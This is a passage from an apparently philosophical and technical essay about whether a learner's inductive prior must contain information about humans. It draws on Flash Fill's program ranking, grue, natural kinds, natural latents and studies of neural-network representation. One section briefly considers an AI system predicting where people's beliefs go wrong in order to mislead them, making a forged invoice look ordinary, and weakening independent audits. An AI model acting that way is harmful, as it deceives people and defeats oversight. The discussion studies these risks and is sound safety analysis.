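A ranking learned from data made the same error when it considered only the text of the programs, because nothing in the text of the wrong program shows that it is silly. Ellis and Gulwani found a better clue in what the program does when it runs. The wrong program reads the first letter of "Rebecca" and then the whole name, so it uses the same letter twice. Programs that people want usually extract each part of the data once. Penalizing overlapping extractions was enough to eliminate "Do. Oliver".

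### Judging programs by what they do

Ellis and Gulwani ranked programs using three kinds of features. Features of a program's text count its operations and record familiar templates, such as parsing a date. Features of its execution trace, the record of its steps on the user's data, show whether it extracts overlapping, repeated or adjacent stretches of text. Features of its outputs show whether the completed column looks like something a user would want.

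To compute the output features, the software looks for a short set of patterns that describes the whole column. It builds the patterns from about 30 tokens, which include names and English words, and treats common words as more probable than rare ones. About a dozen features of this description help predict whether a program is correct. For example, a program is less likely to be correct if it leaves some cells empty or if its column needs many different patterns.

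Suppose a user with a column of medical codes types "[CPT-00350]" beside "[CPT-00350". The simplest program adds a closing bracket to every row, but a later row already has one and comes out as "[CPT-115]]". Because this output doesn't match the others, the new ranking favors a longer program that adds a bracket only where one is missing. In another column, the user extracts "Brenda" from "Brenda Everroad". For later rows, PROSE returned "Judith K." and "Cheryl J. Adams and Binnie", while the new ranking, which had a token for names, returned "Judith" and "Cheryl".

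The ranking combines the features in a weighted sum. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features of a program p, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are their weights, then

P(p) ∝ exp(θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …).

If "overlapping extractions" had a weight of −2, a program with an overlap would be about 0.14 times as probable as an otherwise identical program without one. The software adds up the probabilities of all programs that give the same completed column and chooses the column with the highest total. Ellis and Gulwani set the weights by training on tasks with known inputs and desired outputs, without needing the correct programs.

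The experimenters used 447 string tasks like those above and 488 tasks of extracting tables from text files. For each task, PROSE produced a shortlist of up to 1,000 programs consistent with the examples. The experimenters gave PROSE more examples until the shortlist contained a correct program. One example was enough for 91 per cent of the string tasks and all the extraction tasks. The results therefore measure how well each method chooses from a list known to contain a correct program. A task counts as solved only if every output is correct.

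| Basis for choosing | String tasks solved | Extraction tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the shortlist | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| PROSE's hand-tuned ranking, on its own tuning data | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| Execution trace only, unseen tasks | 46.1% | not applicable |
| Program text only, unseen tasks | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Outputs only, unseen tasks | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| All features, unseen tasks | 83.5% | 69.2% |

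PROSE had an advantage in the comparison because engineers had tuned its ranking to these tasks, yet the learned ranking did better on tasks it had not seen. The learned ranking also depended on PROSE for the shortlist. In both domains, features of the outputs were better guides than features of the program text. On string tasks, accuracy with program text alone fell from 77.9 per cent in training to 57.9 per cent on unseen tasks, while accuracy with outputs alone fell by less than two points.

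### Sorting what the designers put in

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a system like this needs some preferences, but not that they must concern people. Those in Flash Fill and its successors fall into roughly three groups:

| Part of the system | General tidiness | Human conventions | Record of what users wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language | A program reads only its own row | Alphabets, punctuation, formats for dates, times and currencies | Operations selected by studying help forums |
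| Ranking by program text | Fewer pieces, less fixed text | Common separators, rounding to multiples of 5 | Weights, and the tuned preference for prefixes |
| Ranking by execution trace | No overlapping or repeated extractions | None | Weights |
| Ranking by outputs | No outliers or empty cells | Names, cities, dates, English words | Weights |

Some entries come from the later version of the language, described in *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time* (Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues, 2019). This version treats dates and numbers as separate data types, with rules for AM and PM and for placing commas in large numbers.

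The human conventions are sometimes local. If a user types "110" beside "112", the rule could be to round to the nearest ten or towards zero, and "117" in the next row would become 120 or 110 respectively. The ranking that Natarajan and colleagues trained put rounding towards zero first. After they repeated three of the training tasks ten times each and retrained it, it put rounding to the nearest ten first. They used the same method to change whether 3 February appears as "2/3" or "02/03". Neither answer is simpler or truer in any useful sense. A system can get such tasks right only with knowledge of its users' habits or by luck.

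The preferences in the general tidiness column are the best evidence against step 4, because a designer could write down most of them without studying people. The trace features mention no human concept, and alone they raised accuracy on string tasks from 13.7 to 46.1 per cent. But this gain overstates what such preferences achieve without human knowledge, because Ellis and Gulwani learned the features' weights from tasks that people had set. In those tasks, overlapping extractions were a strong sign of a wrong program, and adjacent ones were a weak sign of a right one.

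Tidiness also depends on the vocabulary, so Goodman's problem recurs in a feature that seemed neutral. Software that has a token for a run of digits of any length can match "[CPT-00350]" and "[CPT-115]" to the same pattern. If it had separate tokens for three-digit and five-digit runs, the second code would be an outlier.

Natarajan and colleagues provide a more direct comparison between simplicity and experience of human tasks. They trained rankings on 100 tasks and tested them on 640 others. The table gives the share of those 640 tasks for which the top program was correct:

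| Ranking | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 22% | 60% |
| Shortest program | 37% | 69% |
| Least fixed text | 38% | 60% |
| Short programs with little fixed text | 44% | 72% |
| Trained on 100 tasks | 67% | 83% |
| Hand-tuned, as shipped by Microsoft | 72% | 85% |

The hand-tuned ranking took two years of expert work, and its developers used the test tasks to tune it. With one example, the ranking trained on human tasks scored 23 percentage points higher than the best simple rule. But a second example raised the simple rule's score from 44 to 72 per cent, slightly above the trained ranking's score with one. So in these tasks, the user could have supplied much of what the designers put in by typing another example. A second example cannot help when the competing rules give the same output on every row the user can show.

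Natarajan and colleagues first discarded programs that only print fixed text. This made choosing the shortest program look better, because with a single example the fixed-text programs are the shortest of all. *Programming by Examples* (2017), by Gulwani and Jain, reports a similar test on about 300 tasks. After one example, the shortest program was right only 2.4 per cent of the time, against 14.2 per cent for a random ranking, likely because of programs that print the example back. After four examples, the shortest program was right 94.4 per cent of the time and a trained ranking 98.6 per cent.

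All this evidence comes from spreadsheets, which people fill with names, prices and dates for other people to read. That makes them about the hardest case for doing without human information. A list of first names or a rule about AM and PM would not help with a task about crystal structures, though the user might still have arbitrary habits of notation. Flash Fill shows how designers obtained a good prior for human paperwork, but it does not show that a good prior for physics would need the same source.

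### How much of the 332 bits is human

Ellis and Gulwani estimate that there can be up to about 10¹⁰⁰ programs consistent with the examples. In Rohin Shah's accounting, picking out one of that many equally weighted programs would take about 332 bits, because log₂ 10¹⁰⁰ is about 332. The human contribution must be much smaller.

One reason is that many programs behave alike. A user who wants the years doesn't care which of a million programs extracts them, just as the forum user had no reason to care whether the pattern required digits. In the string tasks, a program chosen at random from the shortlist was completely correct 13.7 per cent of the time. If correct programs make up 13.7 per cent of a list, narrowing the list to them takes log₂(1/0.137), or about 2.9 bits of information.

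General preferences also help narrow down the programs. PROSE had produced the shortlist with a scoring function that mostly favours short, simple programs. Reducing 10¹⁰⁰ programs to 1,000 amounts to about 322 bits of selection, but an engineer can state the preference for short programs in a few lines, and it contains hardly any information about people. The tuned preferences, such as the one for prefixes, contain more of it.

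Choosing from the shortlist using the trace features was correct about 3.4 times as often as choosing at random, a gain of about 1.8 bits. Using all the features was correct about 6.1 times as often, a gain of about 2.6 bits. These figures are rough because they average over easy and hard tasks and leave out whatever human information went into the shortlist. But they suggest that recovering one everyday task may take only a few bits of specifically human information once the language and the general preferences are in place.

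But the system has to store far more than that, because it doesn't know in advance which task will come up. A list of English words with their frequencies takes many thousands of bits, even if a particular column requires only the fact that "Judith" is a name. A later section covers whether such a store counts as a human model. Nothing in it predicts what a person would approve of, but the ranking as a whole does predict which program a person meant.

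### Language models as the prior

A language model can do the same job without a special programming language or a hand-built ranking. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) found that models with only general training did it poorly but improved greatly after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of problems. On a hard set of text-editing tasks, a fine-tuned model solved 82 per cent and Flash Fill 33 per cent. The model usually needed tens or hundreds of attempts, and a computer discarded the programs that didn't fit the examples. It was also less reliable on unfamiliar problems. A smaller version solved 59 per cent instead of 76 when it had been fine-tuned on a different and easier collection. Li and Ellis say that a special-purpose language builds in what its engineers find promising. In a language model, those preferences come from the code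 and text that people wrote. Given pairs such as "NY" and "New York", a model wrote a program with a table of American states, which no analysis of the letters could have produced.

By 2025, fine-tuning was no longer necessary for many such tasks. Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special training for these tasks, averaged 79.7 per cent accuracy on a mixture of table tasks, against 47.3 per cent for PROSE. PROSE still did better on its own collection, at about 95 per cent. GPT-4o also made mistakes that a person would not make. When asked to extract the years in which authors had died, it wrote a program that turned "2-Dec-65" into 2065. The stronger GPT-5 recovered most of the hidden rules in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues. Chan and Cotterell measured the overconfidence of small open models against their benchmark's programs,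 and note that the result may differ for programs that people would consider plausible. *ReaComp* (2026) turns a language model's reasoning into ordinary solvers for text-editing and logic problems. The finished solvers run without a language model, but their methods came from one that had learned from human writing.

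## Whether every learner of the same world arrives at the same predicates

The program-learning systems in the last section got their preferences from people, through engineers, help forums and human writing. Step 4 of the objection is the stronger claim that a prior favouring human predicates can come only from people. The main alternative source is the physical world. People may favour "green" over "grue" because "green" is useful to any creature that has to survive in this world. If so, a machine with enough experience of the same world could arrive at many human predicates without any information about humans.

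### Quine on natural kinds

W. V. Quine's "Natural Kinds" (1969) gives the classic version of this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of nature rather than human interests or actions. Gold and electrons are the usual examples.

Quine noted that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. The encyclopedia entry *Natural kind* quotes his conclusion that without some "prior spacing of qualities" no creature could acquire a habit, because all stimuli would be equally alike. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem makes the same point by counting predicates.

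Quine attributed the spacing to natural selection, which favoured creatures whose sense of similarity fitted the regularities of nature because they made better predictions. *Evolution Quotes* (2012), a blog post that reprints the passage, adds the reservation that people inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity, not the standards themselves. Quine also thought the standards change as people grow up. They acquire several, and science eventually supplies another, on which things are similar if they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science". A zoologist, for example, groups whales with cows even though a whale looks like a fish to a child.

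If natural selection gave humans their predicates, as Quine suggests, then those predicates came from the world, and a machine could get them there too. But that selection happened before t, so it could not have favored creatures that responded to green over creatures that responded to grue. A defender of Quine has to add that a grue detector, like Putnam's imaginary instrument, needs a clock, and that useless parts rarely evolve. This is plausible, and it applies to machines too. A camera with no access to the date responds to light in the same way before and after t, and its designers can leave out the clock without knowing anything about people.

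Natural selection also worked on particular bodies, whose senses differ. *Simple Colours* (2009) discusses Quine's remark that colour is "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that plumage that looks drab to people may look vivid to birds. A machine that measured the full spectrum of light would probably also show that emeralds don't reflect light differently after t, but its measurements would give no reason to put the border between green and blue where English speakers put it. The world therefore gives good grounds for rejecting grue, but much weaker grounds for adopting exactly our "green".

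Nature may also support several classifications. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, asks whether biological groupings are natural because they capture form and function or evolutionary history. He reads Goodman as holding that kinds are relevant to some purpose or other, and that little more can be said in general. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi is more optimistic about science, which keeps revising its categories until they pick out properties that support new generalisations. But a learner has no reason to revise its categories as zoologists do unless it does zoology.

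David Lewis, an American philosopher, went further than Quine in the 1980s by making naturalness an objective feature of properties. On his view, a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and others are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of those few. Green is then more natural than grue whatever language anyone speaks, because which properties are basic doesn't depend on language. This would break Goodman's symmetry and also supply the privileged language that the theory of description length lacks. But it gives a learner no way to find out which properties are basic. It also does little for spreadsheet users, since a definition of "calendar year" in terms of properties like mass and charge would be extremely long.

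In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), John McCarthy wrote that AI has to solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and that natural kinds looked like one to evade. He had in mind a puzzle Quine discusses alongside grue. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf should support the claim that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. A baby avoids the puzzle because its language cannot express the second sentence. McCarthy suggested having a robot frame its hypotheses in a similarly restricted language, inside a larger one with full logic, but he left open what the restricted language should contain.

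A restriction on negated predicates would deal with the leaf without mentioning people. To exclude grue as well, a designer has to know which predicates to leave out, and a designer who copies babies' predicates is supplying information about humans. McCarthy suspected that babies start with a good deal built in. They learn "apple" more easily than "yellow", despite their parents' efforts to teach colour words, which suggested to him that they can pick out individual objects before they learn any language. But if any learner of the same world would pick out apples, the designer would not need to copy this ability from babies.

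### A planet where grue is useful

Stuart Armstrong has described a planet whose inhabitants would find a predicate like grue ordinary. His version of grue switches back and forth at regular times instead of once. The planet has a large blue sun that rises and sets, and several small green suns that never leave the sky. Emeralds always look green. Diamonds look green when only the green suns are up and blue when the blue sun has risen. The inhabitants have an everyday word for this behavior, and they don't need a clock to apply it, because they can identify a diamond by testing its hardness. They would think the opposite predicate ridiculous, but people on a planet with one large green sun and many small blue ones would find it natural.

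On Earth we call such things white. The laws of physics are the same in both places, so a physicist from either planet could explain the other's word. The planets differ in which combinations of facts are easy to learn. On Earth, someone can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, and can read a clock without seeing the object. It would take a strange arrangement to learn that an object is currently grue without knowing either its colour or the time. Armstrong points out that a powerful AI could create that arrangement by hiding things in boxes, smashing clocks and installing detectors for grue. He also gives an example of a contrived-sounding predicate that physics needs. A sum of separate terms for an object's height, speed, temperature and composition sounds as arbitrary as grue, but it is the object's energy.

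A machine that landed on this planet could learn the local predicate by watching, because the blue sun rises repeatedly and the machine would see examples of both halves of the definition. Goodman's t comes only once and lies in the future. A learner can learn from the world whether to use or avoid a switching predicate only if it has experienced some switches. Armstrong's planets also show that two learners need roughly the same surroundings, as well as the same physics, to arrive at the same predicates. A machine that works only with microscope slides or seabed sensors may have little use for many of the predicates people rely on.

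### When two learners must have translatable concepts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed a general reason to expect learners to agree, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. The path of one molecule in a kettle has no noticeable effect across the room, but the temperature of the water does. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of learner will therefore keep roughly the same small set of summaries of a system, and human concepts are mostly names for these summaries.

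In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem about when such agreement is certain, in *Natural Latents*. It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the world. A model contains observable quantities and also latent variables, which are quantities that the agent never observes directly but uses to explain what it observes. The agents' latent variables may be completely different, but the theorem makes three assumptions:

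- Alice and Bb give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.
- They divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- Each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Once Alice knows the value of hers, learning X₁ gives her no further information about X₂, and the same goes for Bob.

Wentworth and Lorell call the last assumption mediation. Alice wants to be sure that her variable A is a function of Bob's variable B, whichever B he uses. The theorem shows that she can be sure of this if and only if A also satisfies redundancy, which means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out A. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

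The proof of the exact version starts from redundancy, which means that A = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Given B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. Since both equal A, A is independent of itself given B, which is possible only if each value of B allows a single value of A. B therefore determines A. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's guarantee has to cover that choice, so A must be a function of X₁, and by the same reasoning a function of X₂. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

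A gas in a closed container is one example, with X₁ and X₂ as the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Temperature also mediates between the regions, because molecular motion is chaotic and, for a given temperature, the details of one region are almost useless for predicting the details of the other. Bob may have a far richer theory of gases than Alice, but she can be confident that his variables determine her "temperature".

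Real cases like this are approximate, and the theorem allows for error. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always match. Knowing the second leaves her with only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who thinks only in terms of the coin's exact bias can also recover Carol's cruder notion almost perfectly.

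This is the most precise argument against step 4, but it assumes that Goodman's riddle has already been resolved. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, whereas someone who projects green and someone who projects grue make different predictions about emeralds first examined after t. The theorem addresses another of Quine's puzzles, that two theories can predict exactly the same observations with entirely different internal structures.

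Translatability is also not enough for a learner of tasks. Suppose Alice records temperatures in degrees and Bob records them using randomly assigned code numbers. Each can translate the other's records perfectly. If a user labels 20 and 22 degrees "comfortable", Alice will naturally extend the label to 21, but Bob has no reason to extend it to his code for 21. Two learners can have the same information and still rank hypotheses differently, and the objection concerns the ranking. Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect learners to use natural latents directly. For example, a system with limited capacity to pass information from one observation to the prediction of another will tend to pass on the smallest summary sufficient for the prediction, though they present this as an intuition, not a theorem.

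Natural latents don't always exist. Among everyday concepts, the best candidates are physical quantities and kinds of object that leave traces in many of their parts. "Oak" probably comes close, since a leaf, an acorn or a piece of bark each identifies the tree. "Stolen" does not, because no part of a stolen bicycle differs from the same part of a bought one. "Tuesday", "doctor" and "tax-deductible" fail in the same way if the observations are of stones, trees and weather, but they may be much better candidates if the observations include people. Newspapers, shop hours and traffic all carry traces of Tuesday, so a learner with access to these could discover the concept unaided. It would still be using information about humans, which it must do according to step 4.

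### How alike neural networks are

Researchers can measure convergence directly in neural networks. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text.

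Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia to test whether vision networks and language models represent the world in similar ways. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped. Complete agreement scores 1, and chance scores about 0.01. Better language models agreed more closely with vision networks, although the highest score was only 0.16. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks were also more like one another. Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a learner has, the fewer representations can serve them all, and that a bias towards simplicity narrows the choice further.

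They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, tend to occur together. If training succeeds, the similarity that such a network gives to a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding them close together in time, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If pictures and sentences were both one-to-one codes for the same events, these probabilities would be the same in either medium, and so would the similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real media are not like this. Nobody can photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". The formula also shows that learners who meet different events, or the same events in different proportions, should end up with different similarities.

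Two years of further tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the width and depth of networks can by themselves raise their similarity scores. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions and measuring how much similarity appeared by chance. After the correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but significant agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise observe that the hypothesis is about a very strong kind of agreement, while the evidence for it, neighbour overlap, is a weak kind.

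The nearest neighbours in a small collection are rather coarse matches. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision network's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks that learn from the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1 per cent, so a photograph of a car has other vehicles as neighbours in both media. Among millions of items, the vision network finds cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent instead, agreement was steady at every collection size. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

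Koepke and colleagues also reported that, among recent language models, agreement with vision models no longer rises with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to the short, untidy Wikipedia captions. When they used careful descriptions of each picture, the trend reappeared in newer models, with a correlation of 0.66 between agreement with vision models and scores on a broad test of knowledge. The trend held when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two networks that handle the same medium. They found no significant relationship between agreement and skill in mathematics.

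The newest positive evidence concerns how networks use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word a direction inside a network, the one that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps the directions in a language model onto those in a vision model. The researchers also took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a picture-describing model's internal representation of one region of an image. The model then named a different object in that region. This result is harder to attribute to an accident of measurement than an overlap of neighbours is.

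Some of the similarity between networks' representations has nothing to do with the world they learn about. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models scored 0.864 for similarity before training and 0.612 after it. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared design, though it uses a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated in wide networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since networks may agree on accidental correlations.

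The most serious difficulty for step 4 is that the networks share a human source of data, which could explain their agreement as well as the physical world does. The language models learned from human writing, and the vision networks learned from photographs that people chose to take, usually with an object of human interest in the middle. Even a vision network trained without labels learns which things occur together from what people photographed. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce convergence on its own. A better test would train a network on instrument readings that nobody had selected for human interest and compare its categories with ours.

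### Shape and texture

Even networks trained on human labels do not always learn the predicates people used to assign those labels. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while a standard network called ResNet-50 chose it about 22 per cent of the time. They concluded that machine recognition relies too heavily on texture.

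In ordinary photographs, cat shapes and cat fur come together, so "cat-shaped" and "cat-textured" both fit the labels. People mostly chose by shape and networks mostly by texture, just as people and a speaker of grue would generalise differently from the same examples. Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on altered photographs in which texture was no longer a guide to the label, and it chose shape more often, about 81 per cent of the time. The network's design therefore allowed it to learn the human predicate, but the original data did not favour shape over texture.

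Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, re-examined the experiment and found three faults. The borrowed textures included colours and bits of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the picture. The human participants also answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows that shape leaks into the textures. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that a conflict between cues shows which one prevails, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

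Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. They blurred away fine texture, took out colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse grid destroys the overall outline, and a finer one also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty people and twelve networks then sorted 800 pictures into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the untouched pictures:

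| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

On this evidence, the older network depended mainly on local shape, and its texture bias was partly a product of the earlier test. Better training brought the same design much closer to people. CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, came closest. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the language was responsible, which may be right, though DeiT came almost as close without captions. Some modern training methods also hide or rearrange parts of pictures, so those networks were trained on something like the test.

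When Burgert and colleagues trained networks on other material, those for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture. These adaptations are sensible, since a field of wheat, for example, has no typical outline. They count against the idea that one set of visual predicates suits every learner, because the useful predicates depend on what the learner has to tell apart.

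### Features that predict well and mean nothing to people

Networks also use features that people cannot see. In one example, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People noticed no change, but a network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Most researchers assumed that such adversarial examples exploit noise, meaning accidental quirks of the training pictures.

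Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested the assumption in 2019 with small photographs in ten categories. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to a different category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "ship" for an obvious dog. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It scored 63 per cent, compared with 10 for guessing and about 95 for normal training.

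In a stricter version, the wrong label depended on the true category, so that every cat, for example, was labelled "deer". A learner that relied on what people see would learn to call cats deer and would get every ordinary photograph wrong. The network still scored 44 per cent on them, so the invisible patterns carry real information about the categories. In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only features an attack-resistant network relied on. A network trained on it resisted attacks much better, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to about 85 per cent.

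Buckner calls this a deeper riddle than Goodman's. Hardly anyone expects grue to work for prediction after t, and the philosophical problem is to explain why. These features do predict correctly on new photographs, so they pass Quine's test for a good sense of similarity, yet natural selection never gave them to us. Quine's argument gave people some reason to trust their own predicates, but not to think that other predicates would fail. Buckner suggests that networks that predict how proteins fold may owe their success to features of this kind, spread across a whole molecule in patterns too complex for people to grasp.

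Buckner leaves open whether such features are real properties of things or artefacts, his term for useful by-products of the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, reliably indicates a bright light but isn't part of the scene. To tell the two apart, he recommends checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world. People and networks also overlap somewhat in how they classify images. Buckner cites an experiment by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone in which people saw meaningless-looking images that fool networks and guessed, well above chance, which labels the networks had given them.

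An adversarial example made for one network often fools others with different designs and training sets, and they tend to make the same mistake. Ilyas and colleagues' result explains this, since the networks have all learned the same predictive features. Learners can therefore converge on predicates that people do not have, so high agreement between networks is not evidence that they agree with us. This counts strongly against relying on convergence to give human predicates to a machine that has no model of humans.

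### Which predicates the world can supply

Step 4 is false as a claim about all predicates. A learner with good instruments and no information about people could acquire temperature, mass and the idea of a solid object that persists through time, because it would predict badly without them. The history of physics and the theorem about natural latents support this better than the measurements on networks do, because the networks' data came from people. The learner could probably acquire broad kinds such as "oak" and "dog" too, at least if it had to deal with trees and animals.

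But having a predicate is different from favouring it for a given task. A learner that knew every natural kind would still have to choose between tanks and sunshine after four photographs that fit both. Learning about the world rules out grue-like rules but leaves many sensible ones. A user can often settle which of these is meant by giving another example or answering a question, and then that information doesn't have to be in the learner's prior.

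The same is true of many predicates whose borders depend on human bodies, such as "green", "loud" or "heavy". People draw the dividing line on a scale that exists independently of them. If a learner already has the scale and knows that the task depends on a single threshold, ten yes-or-no answers can locate it to within about a thousandth of the range.

Step 4 holds for conventions such as date formats and titles. A learner can discover these only from people or from what they have written, and it must already know them to give the right answer after one example.

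Some predicates also depend on people's purposes. A weed is a plant that a gardener doesn't want, and examining the plant won't reveal this. A learner that studied only botany would classify plants more finely than the gardener does, but would have no reason to group dandelions with bindweed. Values depend on people even more. Whether a transit system is fair or a risk is acceptable depends on what people care about. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that even a complete record of human behaviour would not determine what people care about without further assumptions about how they think.

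## Whether a prior that matches human concepts is a model of humans

Step 5 of the objection is that a prior containing information about humans is a human model. This is nearly true by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, which covers anything that represents human judgements or thinking, even implicitly. But they wanted to avoid human models because of what a system could do with one, and a system could do little with some information about humans, such as a list of date formats. Whether step 5 defeats their proposal therefore depends on how a learner comes to match human concepts, and on how much the match would help it predict or mislead a person.

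### Four ways to match

A learner can share predicates with people just because both learn from the same world. A machine that has learned about temperature from its own instruments can often predict which of two pans a person will call hotter, because the person is usually right. But it can't predict when someone who judges by the steam will get the answer wrong. To mislead people, a system has to predict where their beliefs will differ from the facts, which this machine can't do because it has learned only about temperature.

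Such a machine also does little harm to Kumar and Garrabrant's independent audit, though their wording might suggest otherwise. *Thoughts on Human Models* says that human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgements that audit them, which means that each reveals more about the other. But two competent engineers who inspect the same bridge will mostly agree, so each verdict reveals a good deal about the other, and the second opinion is still useful. It loses its value if the engineers would agree whether or not the bridge was sound, for instance because they learned the same mistake from the same textbook. The harmful quantity is the mutual information that remains once we know how good the design is, written I(output; judgement | quality). For a machine that got its concepts from the world, this should be close to zero.

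A learner can also match human concepts because its designers wrote human conventions into it, as Microsoft's engineers did with Flash Fill. Such a system can predict how people write dates and what they consider a tidy column. If it misbehaved, it could use this knowledge to make a forged invoice look ordinary, but not to work out who checks invoices or what they look for. The conventions also don't include values that an error could reverse or an outsider could threaten, so a flipped sign in Flash Fill's ranking would produce badly formatted columns.

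Designers can also fit the prior to human judgements by showing people some cases, recording their answers, and adjusting the prior until it reproduces them. The danger depends on what they ask about. Judgements about which numbers belong together reveal little that a manipulator could use, but the same procedure applied to judgements about which transit designs look good would produce Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model.

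Finally, a system may be able to predict what people will say or believe, including when they are wrong. Most of Kumar and Garrabrant's worries are about this ability, which doesn't require shared concepts. Rane and colleagues describe young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The children believe the tall glass holds more because they lack the adult concept of volume. An adult can still predict their answer, and could use the prediction to trick them into accepting less juice.

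A system can share human concepts without copying the way people think. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) write in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that a system's generalisation needs only to match human concepts in its results, not its process, for people and AI to work together well. This weakens the worry about mind crime, which concerns models detailed enough to resemble a simulated person.

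### The number game

These kinds of match are easier to tell apart in a task small enough to calculate. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Tenenbaum describes a game in which a hidden rule picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A player sees a few numbers that satisfy the rule and judges which others do.

Eight people played. After seeing only 16, they rated most numbers fairly similarly, with 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers of about the same size.

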